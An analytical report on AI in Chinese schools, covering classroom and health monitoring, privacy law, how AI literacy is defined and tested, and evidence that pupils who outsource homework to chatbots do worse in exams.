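The school's intake may have changed. Suppose that 95% of pupils with strong zhongkao scores win university places and 45% of the others do. A school where strong pupils make up 30% of the intake will have an admission rate of 60%. If its reputation improves and strong pupils make up 60% of the intake, the rate will rise by 15 percentage points, half the reported increase, to 75%, even if the teaching is no better.

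An admission rate also means little without the number of pupils who started. If 600 pupils in a year group of 1,000 win places, the rate is 60%. If a third of the year group left before the gaokao, and none of those who left would have won a place, the same 600 would produce a rate of 90%. There is no evidence that Qinqing raised its rate this way.

It is also unclear what the school counts as a university. Sending 90% of its pupils to four-year universities would be extraordinary in a province where only 32% of candidates won such places in 2025, but the figure would be much less surprising if it included three-year vocational colleges. Other things, such as study hours, staff or the number of university places, could have changed at the same time, and Reuters gives no dates that would show whether admissions began to rise before the AI lessons started.

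A fair test would compare Qinqing's pupils with pupils who had similar zhongkao scores at nearby schools without AI lessons. It would cover the same years and count everyone who enrolled. If 200 schools really are using such systems, researchers could make this comparison on a useful scale. Until they do, trials of AI tutors elsewhere are better evidence of what the method can do than one headmaster's admission figures.

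### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried a national rollout of teaching with AI and soon cut it back. In March 2025 its schools began using AI digital textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in some grades. The government had planned to make them compulsory, but after opposition from teachers and parents it let schools choose for the first year, and only about a third adopted them. Teachers complained of technical faults and extra work. In August, two months after a change of president, the National Assembly downgraded the books from official textbooks to supplementary materials, and many schools stopped using them. In China too, the government can put software in classrooms faster than it can persuade or train teachers to use it. But China has no elected opposition that could campaign against such a programme and then reverse it, so an unpopular system would more likely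 fall into disuse, as the rural satellite receivers did, than be withdrawn by a vote in parliament. China also leaves the choice of products largely to local governments and schools, so one bad product would do less damage nationally, but failures would be harder to see. The Korean books were in general use too briefly to show whether AI lessons help children learn, so their withdrawal is not evidence that Qinqing's approach fails.

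## Cameras and health monitoring in schools

Chinese officials often plan AI lessons and AI monitoring together. Shanghai's education commission used the same 2024 plan to create an AI course for grades 4 and 7 and to propose judging lessons with image analysis and speech recognition. But a school could teach the whole AI curriculum without monitoring anyone, and monitoring does not in itself teach pupils how the technology works.

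The national government also wants more monitoring. In the 2026 Action Plan, the Ministry of Education and four other bodies wrote that "student digital records shall be established" so that schools can adapt learning to each pupil's abilities and interests. They want schools to use AI to "analyze classroom teaching behavior" to help teachers improve, and to use large amounts of monitoring data for "real-time early warning" of dangers on campus. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a warning could concern a child who collapses on the running track or a stranger at the gate. The Georgetown introduction to the translation refers to "classroom surveillance of teachers and students", which is blunter than the plan's wording on lessons.

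### What is planned and what is running

Reuters highlighted Guizhou, Yunnan, Shanghai and Beijing in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Local documents and Chinese news reports show that projects in these places are at different stages, and that simpler devices are already in use elsewhere.

| Place | System | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guizhou | Facial recognition and behaviour analysis in classrooms | Under way in November 2026, extent unknown |
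| Yunnan | AI recording and analysis of lessons in 14,000 classrooms | Planned |
| Shanghai | Monitoring of physical and mental health | Research priority in 2024, being deployed in November 2026 |
| Beijing | Health records and warnings about pupils' moods | Planned in 2024, with wider use of AI in schools due by 2027 |
| Gaotai county, Gansu | Health-check robot in a kindergarten, security warnings across the campus | Running in October 2026 |
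| Shenyang, one primary school | Heart-rate monitors with safety alerts | Running in June 2026 |
| Chongqing, two schools | Digital sports records, pens that log handwriting | Running in June 2026 |

Yunnan has the largest project of known size. If each of the 14,000 classrooms holds 30 lessons a week for 40 weeks, the province will have 16.8 million recordings a year, far more than inspectors could watch. The software would therefore make most of the judgements, and people would see only its summaries. Kunming Daily's *云南全学段普及人工智能通识教育* (2026) summarises the "AI + Education" plan that Yunnan issued in August, including its minimum hours for AI lessons, but doesn't mention the recording.

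Reuters does not say how many schools in Guizhou are involved or what the software is meant to detect. The province still seems to be choosing some of its systems. In early December 2026, provincial television news reported on a meeting in the capital, Guiyang, to match AI suppliers with schools' needs.

In 2024, Shanghai's commission listed monitoring pupils' physical and mental health as a task for researchers. By November 2026, Reuters was describing the city as deploying such systems, a description that could cover anything from a few trials to a service in every district.

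Beijing published much more detail in its *北京市教育领域人工智能应用工作方案* (2024). Volunteers would supply data on their diet, sleep, exercise and fitness tests, and the city would keep a health record for each and issue warnings. Pupils could also talk to a virtual "health counsellor", which would flag mood swings and signs of psychological trouble so that someone could step in early. The city does not specify who would see these warnings, or whether it would tell pupils that the counsellor may report what they say. Pupils who think the conversation is private could feel badly betrayed.

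Most of the systems already running are less ambitious. In Gaotai, the robot checks children's hands, mouths and temperature in a few seconds, according to China Education News's *甘肃高台：AI赋能 智慧育人* (2026). The heart-rate monitors in Shenyang, which Xinhua described in June, track how hard pupils are exercising.

A sixth-grader in Chongqing told the state news agency, for *“AI+教育”，如何“加”出未来* (2026), that she had her own digital sports file after software measured the height and take-off angle of her long jump. At Chongqing No. 8 Secondary School, pupils write with pens that send their strokes and pauses to the cloud, and the school uses the data to build a profile of how each pupil learns. The pen can record a 20-second pause accurately, but the data doesn't show whether the pupil was working out the next step or was distracted.

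### From the camera to the inspector

The best-documented classroom system is at a university. In autumn 2026 a screenshot of lecture-hall monitoring at Nanjing University spread online and caused a public row. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes the system from that image and from public bidding documents for the university's Xianlin campus. It works roughly as follows:

1. Cameras film the room, and the system also picks up what people say.
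2. Software finds faces and bodies in the picture. It classes students' heads as raised or lowered and notes whether the lecturer is standing, sitting or walking about. It can reportedly also flag "sensitive words" in discussions.
3. The software turns these observations into figures for the whole class, such as attendance, lateness and the "heads-up rate".
4. Staff who supervise teaching see the figures beside pictures of the room.
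5. They can use the results to assess teaching quality, student engagement and classroom interaction.

The bid was for 31 million yuan and covered 113 rooms, or about 274,000 yuan each.

The screenshot shows 95 students present out of an expected 159, and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, or 88 raised heads. It also lists 70 students as late. If both counts are right, only 25 people in the room had arrived on time. An inspector who saw only these figures couldn't tell whether the lecture was unpopular or the software had started counting too early or missed people at the back.

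On 4 November the university denied that attendance would count towards students' marks. It said that it no longer counted raised heads and did not use facial recognition "without authorisation", as Zhang and Fan (2026) reported for the business news outlet Caixin. "No longer" implies that it once did. Caixin also found that several other universities had similar systems, some of which record how full the front rows are.

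Two days later, a national platform for correcting rumours about education defended the university. Beijing News's *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (2026) quotes the platform as saying that the screenshot came from an online inspection at the university's Suzhou campus in May and was unrelated to the Xianlin refit. The platform also complained that people treat technical options in a tender as functions already in use. This is a fair point, though the university could presumably switch those options on later if it buys them.

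Developers are building tools that infer more than posture. Southwest University in Chongqing used more than 30,000 recorded classes to build a model of "cognition, emotion, and behavior" that is meant to define a good lesson, according to the news site iChongqing. Sun Yat-sen University's platform analyses speech and blackboard writing as well as images. It sends immediate feedback to both teachers and administrators, according to Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*. A teacher who learns in private that she talked for 35 of 40 minutes may try something different next week, but if her headteacher also sees the figure, she may worry more about her appraisal.

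### Attention, emotion and false alarms

A camera can probably judge fairly well whether a pupil's head is up, at least in good light and from the front, and anyone can check the software's count against the video. Attention is much harder to check because nobody can see it. The blogger Ye Kefei, whose article China Digital Times translated, objected that "looking up doesn't mean you're listening". Pupils daydreaming at the blackboard would raise the head-up rate, while those reading the textbook would lower it. Researchers could test the measure by interrupting lessons at random moments, asking pupils what they were thinking about, and comparing the answers with the camera's results. Nanjing University has not published such a test.

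Research casts more doubt on the software's ability to identify emotions. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they concentrate on a hard maths problem or, like Beijing's fifth-graders, pull faces for a camera.

Most mental health warnings can also be false, because most pupils are not in serious trouble. If 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious trouble, a system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will identify 40 pupils correctly and 95 by mistake. About seven in ten warnings will be false, and the system will miss ten pupils who need help. The school could still find it useful if a counsellor talks quietly to all 135 flagged pupils and staff keep watching for pupils it missed. It would do harm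 if teachers treated a warning as a diagnosis or stopped watching the pupils it had not flagged.

Shanghai and Beijing set no maximum error rate in their 2024 plans. Beijing wants an independent body to test AI models for safety before schools use them, and those tests would be a good place to add an error limit.

### Why schools want these systems

Some of these tools have a clear purpose and need little information. A heart-rate alarm might save a child with an undiagnosed heart condition, and the school doesn't need to keep the readings after the lesson. Early help with mental health is an equally good aim. Some unhappy children don't tell any adult, and one counsellor can't talk regularly to a thousand pupils.

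Feedback on lessons could help most in small rural schools, where a teacher may be the only one in her subject, with no colleague to watch her teach. In Chengdu, more than 20 schools in one district use "digital portraits" of teachers, according to the news site Huanqiu. A deputy head with more than 80 teachers said the software recommended that one join a workshop on running a class and that another work with researchers at other schools. The reporter warned against using AI to label people.

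Much of this feedback doesn't require cameras pointed at children. An audio recorder near the teacher's desk could measure how long she talks and how many questions she asks, though it would still record some pupils' voices. A school that wants to help its teachers could start with audio and add cameras only if that proves inadequate.

### Disputes since 2018

Chinese schools have tried similar devices before. In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Secondary School installed a system that scanned pupils every 30 seconds and sorted them by behaviour, such as reading, writing or lying on the desk. It was also meant to read their expressions. That year, schools in Guizhou and Guangxi introduced uniforms with chips that recorded when pupils came and went. In 2019, a primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, had children wear headbands that were supposed to measure concentration from brain signals and showed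 the result in coloured lights on their foreheads. After a video of the headbands spread, the district's education authorities told the school to stop using them.

Also in 2019, China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing put facial recognition in some classrooms to check attendance and behaviour. A Ministry of Education official responded that the ministry would restrict and regulate such uses, and told schools to be very careful with biometric data. Seven years later, the ministry is promoting the analysis of classroom behaviour nationwide.

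Critics in 2026 raised many of the same objections. One WeChat account accepted that teaching and attendance at many universities could improve, but argued that a university should first consult its staff and students and get their consent. Ye expected the cameras to add to the pressure of already brutal competition and teach students to perform for the software. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, which tracks the technology worldwide, adds that children cannot meaningfully consent to surveillance and that constant monitoring erodes trust.

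Some of Ye's argument applies only to universities, which he sees as places where adults exchange ideas freely. Teachers have always watched children, and a ten-year-old doesn't expect privacy from her teacher during a lesson. The bigger change for schools is that what is seen gets recorded. A teacher will soon forget that a boy put his head on his desk, but a digital record of it could last until he sits the gaokao, and an automated profile could count it against him even if he had only slept badly.

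Teachers have reason to worry too. If software flags sensitive words, a history teacher has no way to find out in advance which ones, so she may skip a difficult question from the class even if no official would have objected to her answer.

### What the law requires

China has fairly strict rules on personal data, and three sets of them bear directly on these systems.

| Rules | In force since | Main requirements for schools |
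|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | A specific purpose and real need for sensitive data, such as faces or health records. Separate consent, from a guardian if the child is under 14 |
| Regulations on protecting minors online | January 2024 | Strict limits on which staff can see minors' data, a log of who looks at it, and a compliance audit every year |
| Measures on facial recognition | June 2025 | Another way to prove identity where one exists. Face data normally stays on the device |

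The law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, whether or not it concerns faces or health. The rule covers everyone in primary school and most pupils in the first year or so of junior high. A school that builds digital records for these pupils would therefore normally need their guardians' consent and special rules for handling the data.

Schools could avoid asking for consent, however, because the law allows an organisation to process personal information without it when this is necessary to carry out a legal duty. A school could argue that keeping pupils safe is such a duty. That argument is quite strong for a camera at the gate but weak for software that counts raised heads.

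Consent is also hard to manage in a classroom. If the parents of 38 pupils agreed to behaviour analysis and the parents of two refused, the camera would still film all 40, so the school would have to blur the two, seat them out of view or switch the system off. Parents may also sign because they don't want to annoy their child's teacher. Consent means more if the school first explains what the system does, who sees the data and what the alternatives are, and makes clear that refusing has no consequences. The rumour platform gave universities similar advice about explaining systems in advance.

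The facial recognition measures cover software that identifies people, so a school can't make a face scan the only way through the gate if a card would do. They may not apply to a system that labels an unnamed face "bored", although the general privacy law would still apply if staff could work out who the pupil was. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

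There is little public evidence that regulators enforce these rules against schools. The authorities in Jinhua acted after a video spread, and Nanjing University did not announce that it had stopped counting raised heads until the screenshot had caused an outcry. Serious breaches of the privacy law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, but these penalties are better suited to companies than to public schools, which have no sales. The yearly audits could be more effective for schools. Organisations already have to report the results to the authorities, and if local governments published those for schools, parents in Yunnan could find out what happens to the recordings.

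## How AI literacy is defined and tested

Chinese schools have no standard way to measure whether a pupil understands AI, and for a while they also had competing definitions of AI literacy. The ministry's guidance committee set out its four strands in May 2025, but local governments were writing their own lists. Guangdong published its list that April, and according to Mu, Xie and Hu, it was the first AI literacy framework for pupils from a local education department. Beijing divided AI literacy into three parts, while Shanghai and Hangzhou each chose a different set of four.

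The 2026 Framework sets the same 12 indicators for every province and describes each one at primary, junior high and senior high level, giving 36 descriptions in all. In *培养适应智能时代发展的中小学生* (2026), Cai Ke of Minzu University told China Education Daily that this turns literacy from an idea into a public standard. Teachers have more to work with than before, but they still need tasks and marking rules to go with the descriptions.

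### Three definitions and one pupil

Two international frameworks are the main alternatives to China's. UNESCO's 2024 framework has four dimensions (a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and system design) and three levels (understand, apply and create). The European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a joint draft for review in May 2025 and planned a final version for 2026. According to Mu, Xie and Hu, pupils under the draft framework engage with AI, create with it, manage it and design it, though the final wording may differ.

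Suppose a teacher asks a grade 8 class to use AI to make a leaflet that helps hill walkers avoid poisonous mushrooms. One girl breaks the job into parts and gives a chatbot clear instructions. The chatbot lists a deadly species as edible, but she checks a field guide, corrects the mistake and adds a warning not to eat anything based on the leaflet alone. When her teacher asks why chatbots make such mistakes and how she would build a program that recognises mushrooms from photographs, she can't answer either question.

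| Framework | What a pupil must be able to do | Likely verdict on her |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | Keep people in charge, know how AI works, carry a task through with AI and think critically about it | Good for junior high, except on how AI works |
| UNESCO, 2024 | Put people first, act ethically, use AI techniques and design AI systems | Good on mindset and ethics, patchy on techniques, nothing yet on design |
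| European Commission and OECD, 2025 draft | Engage with AI, create with it, manage it and design it | Good in three domains, weak in design |

Another teacher could reasonably disagree with these verdicts, because the frameworks are not marking schemes. But if every heading counted equally, her technical gaps would affect one of China's 12 indicators, one of the four European and OECD domains, and two of UNESCO's four dimensions. A classmate who trained an excellent mushroom classifier but accepted all its results without question would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A province reporting that 80% of its pupils were AI-literate would therefore have to say which definition it had used.

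### Why China has no standard test

Selena Guo of China Policy told Reuters in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* that widely adopted scoring guides for pupils' AI skills "are still being built". Their developers can now use the 12 indicators, but the ministry's public explanations of the Framework mention no test questions or pass mark.

Wang, Huang and Zhong (2026) write in *新一代人工智能教育的内涵要义、行动框架与实践进路* that the usual test exercises, such as filling gaps in an algorithm or debugging code, measure recall and basic application. These exercises mostly fail to measure how pupils think about AI and solve complex problems. The girl with the mushroom leaflet might do badly on such a test, while a pupil who had memorised ten algorithms could pass it and still trust the chatbot about mushrooms.

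Values are even harder to test. The Framework's first indicator requires pupils to understand that people should make the final decision on important matters and take responsibility for it. Any 12-year-old asked about this in an exam will know the expected answer, whether or not they agree with it. Teachers also struggle to tell whether a pupil or a chatbot produced a good piece of work.

The ministry proposes performance-based assessment, in which pupils tackle a realistic problem and teachers judge both how they worked and what they produced. Cai told the newspaper Science and Technology Daily that regions could build shared banks of tasks with scoring rules (Zhang Gailun, 2026, *人工智能素养框架发布 第一条为何强调“以人为本”*). Pupils would hand in outlines, drafts and notes on their changes, and teachers would question them about the work.

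The questioning is probably the most useful part, since a chatbot can also write a convincing set of rough drafts. But questioning 400 pupils for ten minutes each takes 67 hours, more than Beijing's schools must spend teaching AI to a class over eight years.

Wang, Huang and Zhong would have software collect much of the evidence, including pupils' debugging records and conversations with AI, while teachers would still have a say in the assessment. This would save time, but schools would end up holding long records of what children had typed to a chatbot. *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students*, by Liu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhou of a private AI institute, also proposes a model for assessing pupils.

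A national test also has to stay similar for several years to show whether pupils have improved. But the ministry official who spoke to Jiao promised to keep revising the definition and the requirements for each stage as the technology develops. Test designers usually handle such changes by repeating a core of old questions and replacing the rest. An AI test could do the same if the core covered lasting topics, such as how training data affects a model, rather than the menus of a particular chatbot.

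### Pupils' records and the national sample

In the 2024 Notice, the ministry told officials to "explore" adding AI literacy to two existing systems. They work very differently.

Comprehensive quality evaluation, the school's record of each pupil, covers conduct, academic results, health, the arts and social practice. Pupils log what they have done and select the best examples, and the school checks the entries and files them. Universities can consult the senior high record, though exam scores decide most places. Many localities turn the junior high record into a grade that senior high schools consider in admissions. A school could easily add an AI project to a pupil's record. But the record partly reflects what pupils had the chance to do, so a pupil at a school with a robotics laboratory would have more to show than an equally able pupil at a school without one.

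National compulsory education quality monitoring is a sample survey. The ministry tests some grade 4 and grade 8 pupils in nine subject areas over a three-year cycle. It publishes no marks for individual pupils, so families have no reason to pay for cramming. Neither AI nor information technology is one of the nine areas. Adding AI would be the most direct way to find out whether children in ordinary counties are learning anything from their AI lessons, though the survey doesn't cover senior high.

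The ministry's later announcement of the Framework, *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026), goes further on local assessment. It requires local authorities to include pupils' AI literacy in their education quality assessments and in pupils' records, and to set up regular monitoring for different stages and levels. Xinhua published *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) on 30 November, the same day the ministry released the Framework to the public, so its headline describes a new requirement rather than a completed change. The announcement gives no deadline and doesn't mention the national sample survey, which still seems to be at the "explore" stage.

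It is also unclear what local authorities must monitor. *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework for primary and secondary* (Global Times, 2026) translates the purpose of the monitoring as "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". A county could take that to mean checking how pupils use chatbots, and never test what the pupils understand.

### AI in the entrance exams of Ningxia and Gansu

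Reuters reported that regions including Ningxia and Gansu plan to put AI literacy into "high-stakes school entrance exams ...", but did not say which exam, what format the test would take or how much it would count. Zeng's summary of Gansu's plan for 2025–2030 mentions routine evaluation but no entrance exam. The exam is more likely to be the zhongkao than the gaokao, because provinces and cities have much more control over the zhongkao. Adding a few AI questions to another paper would be a much smaller change than introducing a separate paper whose marks counted towards a senior high place.

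The case for an AI exam is that schools teach what is examined. Schools can easily relabel AI lessons or give the time to mathematics in June, and headteachers would be less likely to do either if AI marks counted. Physical education is a good precedent. In 2019 Yunnan decided to give it 100 marks in the zhongkao, as many as mathematics, and schools there had to take it seriously. But across China, pupils preparing for the PE exam spend much of their time practising the few events that count. An AI exam could similarly lead pupils to memorise model answers about algorithmic bias.

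An exam would also penalise pupils at poorly equipped schools. Suppose AI is worth 10 marks, and pupils at a well-equipped school average 8 while equally able pupils at a village school average 5. If 50 pupils in the county get each total mark near the senior high cut-off, that three-mark gap could put a village pupil behind 150 others. The problem would be serious in Ningxia and Gansu because they are among the poorer regions.

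The obvious remedies for these two problems conflict. A practical test is harder to drill for than a written paper, but pupils with little access to a computer would do worse on it. The ministry official quoted by Xinhua also warned against turning the Framework into new exam-oriented criteria that would add to pupils' workload. Unless the ministry changes its position, Ningxia and Gansu will probably have to choose a low-stakes test. A practical test that pupils only have to pass, with resits, would give schools a reason to teach AI without ranking pupils.

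### Asking pupils or testing them

Many studies of AI literacy ask people to rate their own skills. In a typical questionnaire, pupils rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with a statement such as "I can tell when an AI answer is unreliable". A performance test gives them an answer containing a mistake and counts how many find it. A 2024 review by Tomáš Lintner found 13 self-report scales and three performance-based ones. Nobody had checked any of them for measurement error or for whether they worked equally well across cultures.

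Self-ratings and tests of AI literacy often give different results. Yueqiao Jin and colleagues gave university students a multiple-choice test of generative AI literacy and asked them to rate themselves. The test scores predicted how well students did on tasks with a chatbot better than the self-ratings did. In 2014 the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined many earlier reviews of research on other abilities. They found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance, which means that self-ratings account for only about 8% of the differences in performance.

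Questionnaires can show whether pupils feel anxious about AI or enjoy the lessons. They are a poor basis for reporting on the 2030 target, because a province could raise its score just by making children more confident. The pupils who most need help may also be the least able to tell that they need it, since a child who has never noticed a chatbot make a mistake may conclude that he is good at spotting mistakes.

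### The PISA test of media and AI literacy

The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. In this performance test, pupils will work in a simulated online environment with tools such as social media and generative AI, and will have to decide what to trust. The OECD's joint framework with the European Commission is meant to inform the test. If the test works well, countries will have comparable results on at least part of AI literacy for the first time.

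China may not learn much from PISA's 2029 test of AI literacy. Mainland China has never reported PISA results for the whole country. Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang took part in 2018 and came top in reading, mathematics and science, but they did not sit that year's optional test of global competence. It is not publicly clear whether any mainland province will take the 2029 test. Results from the same four places would be a poor guide to AI literacy in other provinces, such as Gansu, and are unlikely to be available before late 2030.

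### What trials of AI courses have found

Few trials in Chinese schools have measured the effects of AI courses, and the better-known ones tend to lack either an objective test or a comparison group without AI lessons. In Hong Kong, which runs its own school system, Thomas Chiu and colleagues evaluated a new secondary school curriculum in 2022 by surveying 335 pupils before and after it. Pupils felt more competent and more positive about AI afterwards. The survey could not show whether they knew more, and because there was no comparison group, some of the change could have had other causes.

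Chiu and colleagues later criticised the field's reliance on self-ratings and wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test, which 2,390 pupils in grades 7 to 9 took. The questions proved reliable, so researchers now have a reasonable tool for evaluating courses for this age group. The study did not measure the effect of the lessons.

On the mainland, Yun Dai and colleagues compared two ways of teaching AI in upper primary classes. Pupils whose teachers used analogies with human senses and thinking learned more than those who had ordinary direct instruction. Both groups studied AI, so the experiment can't show how much pupils learn from AI lessons compared with having none.

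Trials elsewhere have similar gaps. In the United States, a team including researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a workshop of about 30 hours for some 30 middle school pupils. The pupils understood AI concepts better afterwards, but the sample was tiny and the study had no comparison group. The workshop also provided about as much teaching as Beijing requires in five years.

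In a randomised experiment in Estonia, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly change that rate. But the students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad.

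A year of practice at checking answers might well work better than one short text. Still, the evidence so far suggests that AI courses can teach pupils facts and concepts and often make them more confident. There is much less reason to believe that the courses improve pupils' judgement when a chatbot is wrong, which is probably the part of AI literacy that matters most in daily life.

Jiangsu told every school to start AI lessons in autumn 2026, and so missed a good chance to measure their effect. It could have chosen half the schools by lot to start a year before the others, then tested pupils from both groups in summer 2027 and compared the results. A province that has not started yet could still do this at little cost.

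### What a province would have to measure

A province with 400,000 pupils in grade 8, for example, could estimate how many are AI-literate by picking 150 schools at random, including small rural ones, and testing 30 pupils in each, or 4,500 in total. It would have to take laptops to schools without enough computers, because leaving those schools out would inflate the result.

The test might last 90 minutes and have four tasks worth 10 points each. Pupils would explain how poor training data could cause a model to make errors, get a chatbot to produce a useful plan, find the errors in an AI answer, and decide whether their school should use facial recognition for check-in. Two people would independently mark some of the papers to see whether their marks agreed.

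Before the test, a panel of teachers would estimate how many points a pupil who was only just AI-literate would get on each task. Suppose the total is 24 out of 40, and 70% of pupils reach it. That percentage depends heavily on the panel's choice. If scores average 28.2 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, small changes to the pass mark have large effects:

| Pass mark out of 40 | Share of pupils who pass |
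|---|---|
| 22 | 78% |
| 24 | 70% |
| 26 | 61% |

An official who set the pass mark after seeing the scores could raise the pass rate by 8 percentage points without any additional teaching. The province should therefore publish the pass mark and sample questions in advance.

Testing a sample adds some uncertainty. With 4,500 pupils picked individually at random, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. Picking 30 pupils from each of 150 schools would be less precise, because pupils at the same school share teachers and equipment and so tend to get similar results. If a fifth of the variation in results lies between schools, this sample would be only as precise as about 660 pupils picked individually, with a margin of about 3.5 points. With 150 pupils from each of 30 schools, the margin would be more than 7 points.

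The province would need a survey result of about 83% to claim that at least 80% of its pupils were AI-literate. A rise from 70% to 74% between two such surveys could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points.

Individual scores are much less certain than the provincial figure. On a fairly good test, with a reliability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pupil's score would typically be off by about 3.6 points. A girl whose true level was 26, two points above the pass mark, would fail nearly three times in ten. That error could lose her a place at senior high school if the test were an entrance exam. In a survey it would do her no harm, and weaker pupils who passed by luck would partly offset it.

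## What using AI does to pupils' learning

A pupil could pass an AI literacy test and still learn less history because a chatbot writes her homework. Most research on AI and learning consists of short experiments with tools the researchers chose. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) instead studied pupils in one Chinese county as they took up AI on their own. Their homework marks rose, but their exam marks fell by about a fifth.

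### One county and nine schools

The county is in central China and has more than a million people and a GDP per head of slightly under $6,000 a year. The study covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary pupils, at five junior high and four senior high schools. Most of the other pupils live in remote rural areas.

The local education bureau supplied 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams, along with zhongkao and gaokao results and marks for weekly homework. Pupils open the homework and hand it in on a digital platform, so the researchers could see how long each assignment took.

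The bureau surveyed pupils through their class WeChat groups in late June 2025 to find out when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their AI apps before answering, and more than 96% gave valid answers. Hardly any had used generative AI in autumn 2022, but about 80% had by June 2025. Adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

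The bureau had records only from each pupil's current school, so the researchers had three years of marks for grades 9 and 12 but only one year for grades 7 and 10. Their findings on the entrance exams come from about 8,300 pupils.

### Comparing changes instead of marks

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose one group starts using AI in November and another never does:

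| Group | October average | May average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts using AI in November | 101 | 83 | −18 |
| Never uses AI | 99 | 101 | +2 |

The estimated effect of AI is −18 minus 2, or −20 points. The first group's slightly better starting marks don't affect this estimate, and neither would a May exam that was easier for everyone.

The method assumes that the new users would also have gained 2 points without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. If those pupils had been losing interest in school and would have lost 4 points anyway, the true effect of AI would be −14, and the method would have overstated the loss by 6 points.

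Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison for each group of pupils who started in the same month, then averaged the results.

### Better homework and worse exams

The figures below are percentages of the average mark among pupils who had not started using AI. If that average were 60 out of 100, a 20% fall would be 12 marks.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Length of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | 6–10 months |
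| Time per assignment | 19 minutes less, from about 64 to 45 | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| Zhongkao | −24% | Two years or more |
| Gaokao | −18% | Two years or more |
| Either entrance exam | −7% | All users, however recent |

Performance on the high school entrance exam fell by about 7% on average across all pupils who used AI. Riley (2026) wrote in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that "overall student performance" fell by 24%, but that figure applies only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years, and few pupils in the county were using it by mid-2023.

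The researchers think the loss builds up more slowly on entrance exams, which cover several years of work. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the zhongkao material without it. Monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so the effect appears in them within about six months. If this is right, an experiment lasting a few weeks could miss most of the harm.

Some subjects and pupils suffered more than others:

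| Comparison | Fall in monthly exam marks |
|---|---|
| Subject | Social sciences 27%, maths and sciences 22%, English 17%, Chinese 9% |
| Stage | Junior high 24%, senior high 17% |
| Sex | Boys 21.6%, girls 18.4% |
| Marks before using AI | Top third 24%, bottom third 16% |
| AI use a week | Up to one hour 5%, five hours or more 30% |

Boys reported using AI for more hours than girls, which accounts for most of the gap between them. Teachers said that senior high pupils have more supervised work and tighter limits on AI, which may be why these pupils lost less.

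The results by subject are harder to explain. Pupils reported using AI most for maths (66%) and English (55%), and only 30–40% reported using it for each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses were in the social sciences, which include politics and geography. At most about half of AI users could have used it for politics homework. If only those pupils lost marks, their politics results must have fallen by more than half to produce an average loss of 27%. So either many pupils didn't report what they used AI for, or much of the loss came from something other than copying politics homework. For example, pupils who stop working at home may also follow less in class, which would lower their marks in every subject.

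### Four in five long-term users

Homework outsourcing means getting AI to do the work instead of using it to learn. The researchers couldn't watch pupils do this, so they inferred it from the time taken. Pupils who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, so the researchers counted AI users who finished in under 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who finished in under 45 as outsourcing fully.

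By this definition, 58% of AI users outsourced homework. The share was 81% among those who had used AI for more than five months, including 50% who outsourced it fully. Pupils who outsourced got very high homework marks, in line with how well Chinese chatbots do on similar questions, but very low exam marks. A pupil who worked faster because AI had explained the topic well would also finish in under 50 minutes, but she shouldn't do badly in the exam.

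Pupils who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. They weren't unusually good pupils before they started. This is the study's most hopeful result, but it shows only that these pupils avoided harm. If AI had tutored them well, they should have learned more in an hour than classmates working alone, but their exam marks show no such gain. The researchers warn that the comparison doesn't prove longer homework would restore the lost marks, since these pupils may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

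Outsourcing also makes homework a poor guide to what a pupil knows. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks tended to go with lower exam marks. Something similar seems to have happened at the University of California, Berkeley, where a study of more than 500,000 grades, described in The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, found that the share of top grades in courses with a lot of writing or programming had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT appeared. The rise came mainly from unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gain.

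This is a practical problem for the 2026 Action Plan, which promotes digital records and lessons adapted to each pupil. A system that relies heavily on homework marks could rank a boy who copies everything among the best in the class and give him harder work. Schools that use such systems should give much more weight to supervised work.

Adults in the county could easily have missed the decline. Parents saw excellent homework, and a teacher who teaches a class only one subject sees falls of this size fairly often, in about 4% of monthly observations of pupils who don't use AI. Because few pupils used AI at first, the researchers estimate that it lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. The loss reached 9.9% by June 2025.

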